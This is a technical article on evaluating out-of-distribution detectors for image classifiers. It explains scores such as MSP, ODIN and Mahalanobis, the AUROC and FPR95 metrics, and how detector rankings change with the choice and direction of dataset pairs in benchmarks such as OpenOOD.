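# Evaluating out-of-distribution detectors on many dataset pairs: why small benchmark suites can mislead

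## Out-of-distribution detectors and the dataset pairs that test them

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flags inputs unlike the data a machine-learning model was trained on. It usually works alongside a classifier, a model that sorts inputs such as photographs into a fixed list of classes, so that the system can reject an unfamiliar input or pass it to a person. The detector should accept in-distribution (ID) data, which come from the same source as the training set, and flag data from any other source, called OOD data or outliers. To compare detectors, researchers take one dataset as ID and another as OOD, and measure how well each detector separates the two. The ranking of detectors varies with the datasets chosen.

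### Why foreign inputs need a detector

An ordinary classifier has no way to decline. Miani's thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) gives the example of a network that has learned to tell cats from dogs and still returns one of the two for a picture of a pizza. The reason lies in the last step of the computation. The network produces one raw number per class, a logit $f_k$, and the softmax function turns the $N$ logits into probabilities:

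$$p_k = \frac{\exp(f_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(f_j)}$$

The softmax probabilities sum to 1 over the known classes, so there is no probability left for "none of these". The exponential also grows so fast that a modest lead in the logits becomes a large lead in probability. For example, logits of 4, 1 and 0 give the top class a probability of 0.94. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average top probability was 91%.

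In deployment, this means errors come without warning. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, describe a diagnostic network that encounters a disease absent from its training data and should defer to a human expert. Miani blames overconfidence for the first fatal crash of an autonomous vehicle, whose software mistook the side of a white truck for bright sky.

One remedy is to train the network on collected examples of out-of-distribution inputs, but Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, point out that there can be infinitely many such inputs. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, add that nobody knows beforehand what the outliers will be. This problem remains, and Lee and Kang (2026), in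 *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, say that a deployed detector normally encounters outliers from a source it was not fitted on.

Even in principle, no useful detector can catch every foreign source. Each detector accepts some region of the input space, and a foreign source whose inputs all fall in that region will always pass. In *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) cite a proof that no test of single inputs can work against all other distributions. They conclude that anyone evaluating a detector has to test it against chosen surrogates, which are foreign sources that differ in meaning from the ID data.

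In practice, researchers use existing datasets as surrogates. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Hendrycks and Gimpel, who coined the term "out-of-distribution detection", started doing this because earlier work on deep classifiers had often relied on poor or proprietary data. Existing datasets were free, and anyone could download the same images.

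Coming from another dataset is only a rough proxy for being foreign, though. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, defines a distribution as OOD when almost all of its probability lies where the ID distribution has almost none, as with pictures of cars for a classifier of animals. For image classifiers, it reduces this to labels, so an image is OOD if its true class is not one of the ID classes. By that definition, a blurry photograph of a dog is still ID for a dog classifier, even if it comes from a different dataset.

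### Scores, AUROC and FPR95

A detector consists of a score $S(x)$, which gives each input $x$ a number, and a threshold $\lambda$, which turns that number into a decision. If high scores indicate out-of-distribution inputs, the detector flags $x$ when $S(x) \ge \lambda$. Many papers use the opposite sign, with high scores for in-distribution inputs, but the two conventions are equivalent. Lowering the threshold catches more outliers but also rejects more in-distribution inputs.

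Plain accuracy is a poor measure here, since a detector that never flags anything scores well whenever outliers are rare. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs flagged against the share of ID inputs flagged as the threshold moves through all its values. The area under it has a simple meaning, the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random ID input, with ties counting half:

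$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(S(x_{\text{OOD}}) > S(x_{\text{ID}})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(S(x_{\text{OOD}}) = S(x_{\text{ID}})\big)$$

Suppose four ID images get the scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.45, and four OOD images get 0.15, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.80. Comparing each ID image with each OOD image takes 4 × 4 = 16 comparisons.

| OOD score | ID scores below it | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.05, 0.10 | 2 |
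| 0.50 | all four | 4 |
| 0.60 | all four | 4 |
| 0.80 | all four | 4 |

The detector ranks 14 of the 16 image pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 14/16 = 0.875. Perfect separation gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling them all or adding a constant to each doesn't change it. Hendrycks and Gimpel suggested grading AUROC values from "excellent" (above 0.9) down to "fail" (below 0.6), but called the scale debatable.

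On a second set of outliers, the same detector gives scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.08 and 0.30. The first two exceed no ID score, the third exceeds one and the last exceeds three, so the AUROC is 4/16 = 0.25. This is worse than random scoring, which would give 0.5 on average. The outliers tend to get lower, more familiar scores than the ID images, so a threshold will reject ID images before it rejects outliers.

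Reversing the sign of such a detector's score raises its AUROC on the second set to 0.75 but lowers it on the first set from 0.875 to 0.125. Choosing the right sign requires knowing which outliers will appear, which nobody knows in advance.

The other common measure, FPR95, is calculated at a single threshold. Liang and colleagues define it as the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts at the threshold where it accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. With only four ID images, the detector must accept all four to reach 95%, which puts the threshold just above 0.45. It then accepts one of the four outliers in the first set (the one scoring 0.15), for an FPR95 of 0.25, and all four in the second set, for an FPR95 of 1.

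The meaning of "FPR", or false positive rate, depends on which inputs count as positives. Liang and colleagues count ID inputs as positives, while Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs. Under the second convention, the rate is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers. Tajwar and colleagues point out the clash and call this second quantity FNR@95. On the first set of scores above, it is 0.5 instead of 0.25. AUROC is the same under either convention, which is one reason to prefer it when comparing numbers across papers.

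### Five basic detectors

MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector all use an already trained classifier without changing it. The likelihood detector and the typicality test instead need a generative model, which learns the distribution of the inputs and does not require class labels.

**MSP.** The maximum softmax probability is the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel. It takes the classifier's highest class probability and treats a low value as a sign of foreignness:

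$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(x)$$

This can work despite the 91% on pure noise, because detection only requires outliers to get lower top probabilities than ID inputs. If real digits get 99%, then 91% is low by comparison, even though it is absurd as a measure of confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that outliers do tend to get lower top probabilities than correctly classified ID inputs in images, text and speech.

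**ODIN.** Liang and colleagues kept the top probability and added two adjustments. They divide every logit by a constant $T$, the temperature, before the softmax, and they shift each pixel of the image by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the top probability:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log \max_k p_k(x;T)\big), \qquad S_{\text{ODIN}}(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(\tilde{x};T)$$

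The temperature keeps the softmax from saturating. At $T=1$, the logits (10, 0, 0) and (20, 0, 0) give nearly equal top probabilities, both above 0.9999. At $T=1000$, both probabilities are just above one third, but the second exceeds it by about twice as much as the first. In experiments, shifting the pixels tends to raise the top probability of ID images more than that of outliers, which widens the gap between them. Liang and colleagues chose the temperature and the size of the shift with the help of images from the outlier datasets.

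**The Mahalanobis detector.** Lee and colleagues looked one step earlier in the network, at the features $h(x)$, the list of numbers from which the last layer computes the logits. Their concern was that an input can lie far from all the training data and also far from the boundary between classes, in which case the softmax is confident for no good reason. From the training data they compute the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which records how widely the features spread in each direction. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class average, measured in units of that spread:

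$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1, a shift of 10 units in the first adds 1 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, and the same shift in the second adds 100. The full 2018 method also shifts the pixels as ODIN does and sums scores from several network layers using fitted weights. Tajwar and colleagues use only the last set of features because the original weights were tuned on outliers. Lee and Kang still use this distance in their 2026 reference score, which combines the distance to the nearest class with the variance of the distances to all classes.

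**The likelihood detector.** Here a generative model with parameters $\theta$ assigns each input a probability density $p_\theta(x)$, and low density counts as foreign:

$$S_{\text{lik}}(x) = -\log p_\theta(x)$$

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trace the proposal to use density for detection to a 1994 paper by Bishop. A classifier has had little to learn from where training data were sparse, so nobody should trust its answers there. Normalizing flows such as Glow can compute the density exactly, and variational autoencoders can approximate it. But Nalisnick and colleagues found that models of everyday photographs give higher density to pictures of house numbers than to their own training data.

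**The typicality test.** That failure prompted Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, to flag inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. For a single input the score is

$$S_{\text{typ}}(x) = \big|-\log p_\theta(x) - \hat{H}\big|$$

where $\hat{H}$, an estimate of the model's entropy, is the average of $-\log p_\theta$ over the training data.

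A likelihood can be too high for an input to be a typical sample, because the probability of landing in a region is density times volume, and in many dimensions volume matters more. A 32 × 32 colour image, for example, has 3,072 values. In a 3,072-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each dimension, density is highest at the centre, yet practically every sample lies in a thin shell at a distance of about $\sigma\sqrt{3072} \approx 55\sigma$. For this Gaussian, the typicality score at distance $r$ from the centre is $\tfrac{1}{2}\big|3072 - r^2/\sigma^2\big|$. It is zero on the shell and 1,536 at the centre, which the likelihood detector would rate as the most familiar point.

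In its original form, the test averages $-\log p_\theta$ over a batch of inputs that arrive together. To set the threshold, Nalisnick and colleagues draw many random batches from held-out ID data, score each one and take a high quantile of the scores. The test misses any outlier whose likelihood falls in the ordinary ID range.

### The datasets and the number of possible pairs

A few image collections recur throughout this literature:

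- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, in colour and only 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images in 100 classes, and comes from the same parent collection.
- SVHN consists of colour photographs of house numbers, also at 32 × 32 pixels.
- CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces.
- MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, in greyscale at 28 × 28 pixels.
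- ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs. Its usual version, ImageNet-1K, has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, and Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version with 200.

A dataset pair consists of one ID dataset and one OOD dataset, written ID → OOD. To run the test CIFAR-10 → SVHN, a researcher trains a model on the CIFAR-10 training images, uses the detector to score the test images from both datasets, and computes the AUROC from the two sets of scores. SVHN → CIFAR-10 is a separate test with its own AUROC, because its model is trained on the house numbers in SVHN.

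Order matters because one dataset in each pair is ID and the other is OOD, so $n$ datasets give $n(n-1)$ pairs. Five datasets give 20 pairs, and twenty give 380. With a fixed model design, testing all the pairs takes only $n$ training runs, because one model per ID dataset serves every pair with that ID dataset. The 380 pairs therefore take 20 runs.

Papers usually report results on far fewer dataset pairs. The table counts the pairs of image datasets in the main comparisons of five of the works above. For the paper on likelihoods, it counts the pairs on which the authors reported the failure.

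| Work | ID datasets | Pairs | Pairs with noise as the outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Liang and colleagues, 2017 | 2 | 14 | 4 |
| Nalisnick and colleagues, 2018 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Tajwar and colleagues, 2021 | 3 | 16 | 0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | 4 | 22 | 0 |

These counts somewhat overstate the variety of the pairs. Liang and colleagues used Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, a collection of scenes, each in a cropped and a shrunk version, so the ten pairs that don't use noise as outliers draw on three outlier sources. The 22 pairs of OpenOOD v1.5 involve 13 datasets, which could form 156 ordered pairs, including those with overlapping classes.

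Papers also differ in which handful of pairs they use. Zhang and colleagues surveyed the choices in more than 100 recent papers from the main conferences and found no consistent pattern, which makes results hard to compare across papers. They responded with a standard benchmark suite, a fixed set of pairs on which everyone compares detectors.

A suite can instead be an enumerated collection, which follows from a stated rule such as "all ordered pairs of these $n$ datasets", so that no one picks a pair by hand. Dauncey and colleagues came close to this on a small scale. They trained three kinds of generative model on each of five datasets and evaluated them on all five, which covers the 20 ordered pairs of distinct datasets. For detectors that rely on a classifier, the rule needs exceptions, because a dataset without class labels cannot be the ID dataset and two datasets that share classes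 do not make a fair pair. Tajwar and colleagues had three ID datasets, which were also among their seven OOD datasets. That gives 18 pairs of distinct datasets, and excluding pairs with overlapping classes left 16.

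## How a ranking depends on which pairs are counted

The papers that introduced MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector each reported that the new detector beat earlier ones on a handful of dataset pairs. In 2021, Tajwar and colleagues reran all three on the same 16 pairs, using the same trained networks. No detector was best on every pair, and the two strongest swapped places when the networks were trained on less data.

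### Three detectors on the same 16 pairs

Tajwar and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN as ID datasets and took outliers from these three and from CelebA, Tiny ImageNet, LSUN and STL-10. They left out two pairs because of overlapping classes: CIFAR-10 → STL-10, which share nine of their ten classes, and CIFAR-100 → CelebA, because CIFAR-100 has classes for people. They kept Tiny ImageNet, although it has a few classes similar to those of the CIFAR datasets, partly because earlier papers had used it.

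For each ID dataset, Tajwar and colleagues trained a ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer image classifier, and averaged the results of three runs. The detectors saw no outliers before the test. ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector normally shift the pixels of each input, but the researchers found no principled way to choose the size of the shift without outliers, so they set it to zero. ODIN then reduces to MSP with a temperature of 1,000.

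They also added their own detector, Pairwise OOD Detection (POD). For each class, it averages the squared distances between the input's features and those of 20 training images from that class. Its score is the smallest of these averages.

The table shows how many of the 16 pairs each detector won, judged by AUROC, first with the full training sets and then with a tenth of each.

| Comparison | Full training data | A tenth of the data |
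|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis vs ODIN | 12–4 | 3–13 |
| Mahalanobis vs MSP | 14–2 | 7–9 |
| Mahalanobis vs POD | 12–4 | 6–10 |
| POD vs ODIN | 12–4 | 3–13 |
| POD vs MSP | 13–3 | 13–3 |
| ODIN vs MSP | 14–2 | 13–3 |

With full training data, the Mahalanobis detector looks like the best of the four, but it loses to ODIN on CIFAR-10 → SVHN, CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 → STL-10. The two tie on SVHN → CelebA at an AUROC of 0.970, and Tajwar and colleagues broke the tie in ODIN's favor with a second error measure. Many of the Mahalanobis detector's wins are also narrow. On the network trained on SVHN, it beats ODIN five times, each by less than 0.01. Its largest win is on CIFAR-10 → CelebA, by 0.760 to 0.676.

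With a tenth of the data, four of the six comparisons reverse. Between ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector, the winner changes on 11 of the 16 pairs. ODIN gains ten of these and loses CIFAR-10 → SVHN, where its AUROC falls from 0.957 to 0.555 while the Mahalanobis detector still reaches 0.897. Because of large losses like this one, ODIN is the clear winner by number of pairs won (13 of 16) but not by mean AUROC over all 16 pairs (0.778, against 0.776 for the Mahalanobis detector).

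Tajwar and colleagues attribute the Mahalanobis detector's decline to its covariance matrix, which takes a lot of data to estimate. A ResNet-34 produces 512 features per image, so the matrix has 512 × 513 / 2 = 131,328 distinct entries, while a tenth of CIFAR-10's training set is only 5,000 images. This explanation fits the results for POD, which needs no covariance matrix and overtakes the Mahalanobis detector when data are scarce. But the classifiers also got much worse, with accuracy on CIFAR-100 falling from 79% to 37%, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the decline came from poorer features and how much from a poorly estimated matrix.

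Tuning on outliers doesn't remove the reversal either. When Tajwar and colleagues tuned both detectors on outliers from the pair being tested, the Mahalanobis detector led ODIN 11–5 with full data but trailed 6–10 with a tenth of the data.

### Two toy datasets

To show that the problem is not just an accident of the networks or the training, Tajwar and colleagues constructed two small datasets of points in the plane, each with two ID classes and one group of outliers. They compared MSP, applied to a linear classifier, with a detector that scores a point by its distance to the nearest training point. Used as classifiers, both methods label every ID test point correctly.

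A linear classifier separates two classes with a straight line, and its top probability depends only on a point's distance $d$ from that line:

$$\max_k p_k = \frac{1}{1+e^{-sd}}$$

where $s$ is a positive constant that sets how steeply confidence rises. MSP therefore flags points near the line and accepts points far from it, whether or not there were any training data nearby.

In the first dataset, everything lies along a diagonal. One class clusters around (−10, −10), the other around (−2, −2), and the outliers around (6.5, 6.5).

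1. If the line runs midway between the classes, it crosses the diagonal at (−6, −6). Both class centres are then about 5.7 units from it, and the centre of the outliers is about 17.7 units from it.
2. With $s = 1$, the top probability is about 0.997 at the class centres and 0.99999998 at the centre of the outliers.
3. Every outlier gets a higher top probability than every ID point, so MSP has an AUROC of 0.
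4. The outliers are about 12 units from the nearest class, while an ID test point usually has a training point within a few tenths of a unit. The distance detector has an AUROC of 1.

In the second dataset, the first class has nine points on a ring around (−5, −5) and six stray points near (−0.8, −0.8). The second class has 15 points on a ring around (8, 8). Both rings have a radius of 2.5. The ten outliers cluster around (0, 0), next to the stray points. Half of the ID points are for training and half for testing.

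1. A line midway between the stray points and the second ring crosses the diagonal near (2.7, 2.7). The outliers are about 3.8 units from it, and the closest ID points about 5.
2. The outliers therefore get the lowest top probabilities, and MSP has an AUROC of 1.
3. The outliers are only about 1.1 units from the stray points, some of which are in the training half.
4. Neighbouring points are 1.7 units apart on the first ring and 1.0 on the second, and some of a test point's neighbours are themselves test points. Many ID test points are thus further from the training data than the outliers are, and the distance detector has an AUROC of only 0.325.

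The last number depends on measuring distance to the nearest training point. When Tajwar and colleagues instead used the average distance to each class, as POD does, the distance detector reached an AUROC of 1 on the second dataset, because a few stray points have little effect on an average. When they also averaged over both classes, the AUROC fell to 0, because the outliers lie between the classes. The second dataset is therefore a counterexample to the nearest-point rule, and other distance rules may need different counterexamples.

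At any threshold, MSP accepts two half-planes, one on each side of the classifier's line, while the nearest-point detector accepts a disc around each training point. Neither region contains the other, so we can construct outlier datasets that favor either detector. In the first dataset, the outliers lie inside a half-plane but outside all the discs, so only MSP accepts them. In the second, they lie inside a disc but close to the line, so only the nearest-point detector accepts them.

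The same construction works for any two detectors whose accepted regions only partly overlap. Suppose both thresholds accept 95% of ID inputs. Someone can make the first detector do worse by choosing outliers that it accepts and the second rejects, or make the second do worse by choosing the reverse. The first detector is sure to do at least as well as the second on all possible outliers only if its accepted region lies entirely within the second's.

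This argument does not establish how often each arrangement occurs among real images. One detector could do worse only on contrived outliers and still be the better choice in practice, so the counts on real pairs matter. A 12–4 split suggests that neither arrangement is rare.

### How often a small suite picks the other winner

If we treat the 12–4 split with full data as the truth, the Mahalanobis detector is better overall on the 16 pairs. A researcher who tests both detectors on one randomly chosen pair has a 4/16, or 25%, chance of finding ODIN ahead.

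With three random pairs, there are 560 possible suites. ODIN wins a majority if the suite contains two of its four winning pairs and one of the other twelve, which can happen in 6 × 12 = 72 ways, or three of its winning pairs, which can happen in 4 ways. That makes 76 suites out of 560, or 13.6%. The same count for larger suites gives:

| Pairs in the suite | Possible suites | Suites where ODIN wins a majority | Share |
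|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 25% |
| 3 | 560 | 76 | 13.6% |
| 5 | 4,368 | 276 | 6.3% |
| 7 | 11,440 | 220 | 1.9% |
| 9 | 11,440 | 0 | 0% |

If the pairs are chosen at random, a handful will usually identify the right winner, though the one-in-seven error rate with three pairs is still high. Someone who has seen all 16 results can deliberately pick ODIN's four winning pairs and report that it won every comparison. A random draw of four pairs would produce that result only once in 1,820 times. Adding any three other pairs would still leave ODIN with a 4–3 majority.

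The percentages are based on pairs drawn at random, but researchers reuse the datasets of earlier papers and often train on only one or two ID datasets, so their pairs come in related groups. For example, two of ODIN's four wins are on the network trained on CIFAR-100. The calculation also treats every win as certain, including wins by a few thousandths, which might not be statistically significant.

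Excluding pairs for honest reasons can also favour one detector. The Tiny ImageNet and LSUN images in the 16 pairs are shrunk versions, which Zhang and colleagues exclude from OpenOOD v1.5 because resizing left visible artifacts that make detection trivial. The Mahalanobis detector beat ODIN on all six of the pairs concerned. Without them, its lead shrinks from 12–4 to 6–4, and ODIN wins a majority of pairs in 40 of the 120 possible three-pair suites, or 33%, more than double its share when all 16 pairs are included.

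When more than two methods are compared, the choice of datasets can make more of them look best. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) ranked 13 forecasting models on subsets of 13 datasets. With a suitable choice of four datasets, the number most studies in that field use, 6 of the 13 models (46%) could come first and 10 (77%) could make the top three. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong model as best by about 40%. These percentages don't carry over to OOD detectors, but the mechanism is the same, because each model needs only one favourable subset among hundreds.

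An older paper, *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), describes a public collection of datasets for classifying time series and demonstrates the danger of partial reporting. It presents a "novel" distance measure that beats the baseline on all twenty datasets shown, but the measure's inventors considered it worthless and had hand-picked those datasets for the demonstration. The paper notes that an outsider has essentially no way to tell whether someone chose a subset before or after seeing the results.

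### OpenOOD and its rankings

OpenOOD is the main attempt to take the choice of dataset pairs away from individual researchers. Its first version appeared in 2022, and Zhang and colleagues published version 1.5 in 2023. They criticise the first version for relying mostly on small datasets and on single training runs. The first version also let some detectors train on outliers whose classes reappeared in the test, which turned detection into ordinary classification.

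They wanted a standard because, in their survey of more than 100 papers, they found inconsistent choices of pairs, images with known artifacts, and methods tuned on the test outliers. Papers on open-set recognition, which is much the same problem, were more consistent but worked on a small scale. They often split one dataset, with six classes of CIFAR-10 as ID and the other four as OOD. The inconsistency continued after the first version of OpenOOD came out.

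Version 1.5 compares nearly 40 methods on four benchmarks, one for each ID dataset: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K. Each benchmark divides its outliers into near-OOD, which closely resemble the ID data, and far-OOD, which plainly differ from them. When CIFAR-10 is the ID dataset, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are near-OOD, while digits, house numbers, textures and scenes are far-OOD. ImageNet's classes are too varied to divide outliers by content, so Zhang and colleagues divided its outlier datasets by how hard they were to detect.

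No method won on every benchmark. The table shows how much the ranks changed for eight of the 19 detectors that work on an already trained classifier and have results in all four columns. Rank 1 is the highest average AUROC, and tied detectors share the better rank.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 1 | 9 | 15 | 7 |
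| RMDS | 2 | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| ViM | 3 | 14 | 14 | 3 |
| Temperature scaling | 4 | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| MSP | 5 | 2 | 7 | 15 |
| Mahalanobis | 10 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| ODIN | 11 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| ASH | 16 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

KNN measures the distance from an input to the nearest training images in feature space. RMDS corrects the Mahalanobis distance with a background score from a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how much of the input's feature vector falls outside the usual pattern of the training data. Temperature scaling is MSP with an adjusted temperature. ASH removes most of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest before computing a score.

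KNN and ASH nearly swap ranks between the first column and the third. On near-OOD for CIFAR-10, KNN has an average AUROC of 0.906 and ASH 0.753, a gap many times larger than the variation between training runs. On near-OOD for ImageNet-1K, ASH has 0.782 and KNN 0.711. Zhang and colleagues also used different networks for these two columns, an 18-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one for ImageNet-1K. But the network can't be the whole explanation, because ASH is also ahead of KNN on ImageNet-200, where the network has 18 layers, as it does for CIFAR-10.

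The last two columns give the cleanest comparison because they share one ID dataset and one trained network, so only the outliers differ. From near-OOD to far-OOD data, ViM rises from 14th to 3rd, while temperature scaling falls from 3rd to 13th and RMDS from 4th to 14th. A paper would recommend ViM over temperature scaling if it tested only on far-OOD data, and the reverse if it tested only on near-OOD data.

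Ranks exaggerate some of these differences. On near-OOD for ImageNet-1K, the top ten detectors have AUROCs within 0.035 of each other, so a small change can move a detector several places. Although the choice of pairs has a large effect on the ranking, some positions hardly change. ASH ranks first in both ImageNet-1K columns, and the plain Mahalanobis detector ranks 17th of 19 in every ImageNet column.

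Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of a single winner partly to inconsistent evaluation, which they take as a reason for a common benchmark. They are probably partly right, since detectors developed on different pairs will suit different pairs. But inconsistent evaluation can't be the full explanation, because the winner still changes with the outliers on the two toy datasets, which have no history of detector development.

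OpenOOD's public leaderboard has no overall winner either. *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) has six separate leaderboards, one for each of the four benchmarks and two for versions of the ImageNet tests that add altered ID images, such as blurred ones. According to GitPedia's *OpenOOD*, an automatic copy of the project's front page from June 2026, the code now includes newer detectors such as SCALE and AdaSCALE, but version 1.5 is still the latest release and its outlier datasets are unchanged, so the benchmark still uses the same pairs.

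These newer detectors have overtaken the leaders of 2023. On the ImageNet-1K benchmark, *AdaSCALE* (2025) reports that the best earlier method was SCALE for the 50-layer ResNet and OptFS on average over eight network designs. AdaSCALE beats SCALE on that ResNet and OptFS on that average, for both near-OOD and far-OOD data. So one detector can lead across a standard benchmark, at least for a while, but how far that lead extends beyond the benchmark is an open question.

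### Whether a standard suite settles the matter

Defenders of standard suites can rightly say that they solve the part of the problem that comes from selective reporting, since nobody can leave out unfavourable pairs if everyone has to test on the same ones. OpenOOD fixed its pairs before a new detector came along, which removes the doubt that *The UCR Time Series Archive* raised about when someone made the selection. OpenOOD v1.5 also sets aside outliers for tuning, from classes that do not appear in the test, so a detector need not be tuned on the test outliers.

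A standard suite still reflects its designers' selection of pairs, and that selection can change which detector ranks higher. The Mahalanobis detector leads ODIN by 12–4 on the pairs used by Tajwar and colleagues. OpenOOD v1.5 reports eight averages, near and far for each of four ID datasets, and ODIN leads by 6–2 on these. Both suites are reasonable, but they support opposite conclusions about which detector is better.

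Part of this disagreement comes from different networks and settings, but the selection of pairs matters even when those are held fixed. Leaving aside Tiny ImageNet, which the two suites use in different versions, only four pairs appear in both: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as ID datasets, each with the other and with SVHN as outliers. With the same networks and detectors, the results of Tajwar and colleagues show a 12–4 lead on their own selection but a 2–2 tie on the four pairs shared with OpenOOD.

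Other areas of machine learning share this weakness. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) showed on several popular benchmarks that a different choice of tasks can substantially change which algorithm looks better. They argue that every benchmark reflects a view of what is important, and that a whole field can gradually adopt that view. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) adds that curated suites are usually static, with no procedure for updating the selection when new datasets or models appear.

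A new set of outliers directly tests how well a ranking carries over. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) keeps ImageNet-1K as the ID dataset but takes its outliers from ImageNet's validation set, and compares 21 detectors on eight classifiers. For every classifier, a detector from the Mahalanobis family is the best or within 2.3 percentage points of the best. Detectors that reshape activations or weights, as ASH does, are the weakest group. In OpenOOD v1.5, ASH came first on ImageNet-1K and the plain Mahalanobis detector came 17th.

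The reversal is less complete than it sounds, because the Mahalanobis family includes improved versions, one of which, RMDS, already ranked 4th on near-OOD for ImageNet-1K in OpenOOD v1.5. Most of the eight classifiers are also newer designs than the 50-layer ResNet, and Zhang and colleagues had already found that ASH does much worse on transformers, a newer type of network, while RMDS does better. But the 50-layer ResNet is one of the eight, and a Mahalanobis-type detector ranks at or near the top for it too.

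The new outliers are also much harder to detect. For one large classifier, EVA02-L, the average FPR95 is 21.2% on other OOD datasets and 65.0% on these. A good score on the established datasets was therefore a poor guide to performance on the new one, even when the detector was chosen separately for each dataset.

If rankings change with the pairs, researchers can stop looking for a single best detector and ask which one suits each situation. Tajwar and colleagues drew this conclusion in 2021, calling the general problem too broad and recommending narrower settings in which detectors might behave consistently. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) took a similar approach in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, using four ID datasets and several ways of training. They sorted outlier datasets into near, middle and far by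 a measured distance instead of by judgement, and used statistical tests to identify groups of detectors that did not differ significantly from the best.

They found that rankings change systematically with the classifier's architecture and the outliers' distance from the training data. With convolutional networks, such as ResNets, detectors based on the margin between the classifier's top choices do best on near-OOD data, and detectors based on the geometry of the features become more competitive as the outliers get more distant. With fine-tuned transformers, a third group of detectors does best. These measure how much of an input's features can't be reproduced from a compact description of the training data.

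Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then tried to predict a shortlist of good detectors from eight measurements of a trained classifier's features and weights, without any outliers for that classifier. They fitted the predictor on one network design and applied it to another. The shortlist's average shortfall from the best possible choice was 55–80% smaller than the shortfall from always using the strongest single detector. This comparison favors the shortlist because it uses only the result of the shortlist's best detector, and a user without outliers would not know which one that is.

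## Pair direction: why swapping the two datasets changes the result

A detector that does well on A → B can do badly on B → A. On some pairs, it is nearly perfect in one direction and worse than random in the other. Swapping the datasets can also change which of two detectors is better, so the best detector can differ between two benchmark suites made from the same datasets.

### What a swap changes

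Let $S_A$ be a detector's score after training on dataset A, $S_B$ its score after training on B, and $a$ and $b$ random test inputs from A and B. Leaving ties aside, the two tests measure

$$\text{AUROC}(A \to B) = P\big(S_A(b) > S_A(a)\big), \qquad \text{AUROC}(B \to A) = P\big(S_B(a) > S_B(b)\big)$$

Swapping the datasets replaces the trained model and so changes which inputs the detector accepts. It also reverses the inequality, because the detector should now flag the inputs it was previously meant to accept, and accept those it was meant to flag.

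If a detector ignores its training data and gives brighter images higher scores, $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the same function, and the two AUROCs add up to 1. For example, an AUROC of 0.9 on A → B means an AUROC of 0.1 on B → A. A detector that is perfect in both directions has a sum of 2. A sum close to 1 suggests that the ID data hardly affected the order of the scores, although random scores also give a sum of 1.

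Real detectors can come very close to this. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) compared several detectors built on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The four below each use a diffusion model trained on the ID dataset.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | SVHN → CIFAR-10 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
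| Likelihood | 0.091 | 0.990 | 1.081 |
| Complexity-corrected likelihood | 0.921 | 0.080 | 1.001 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.390 | 0.951 | 1.341 |
| MSMA | 0.957 | 0.976 | 1.933 |

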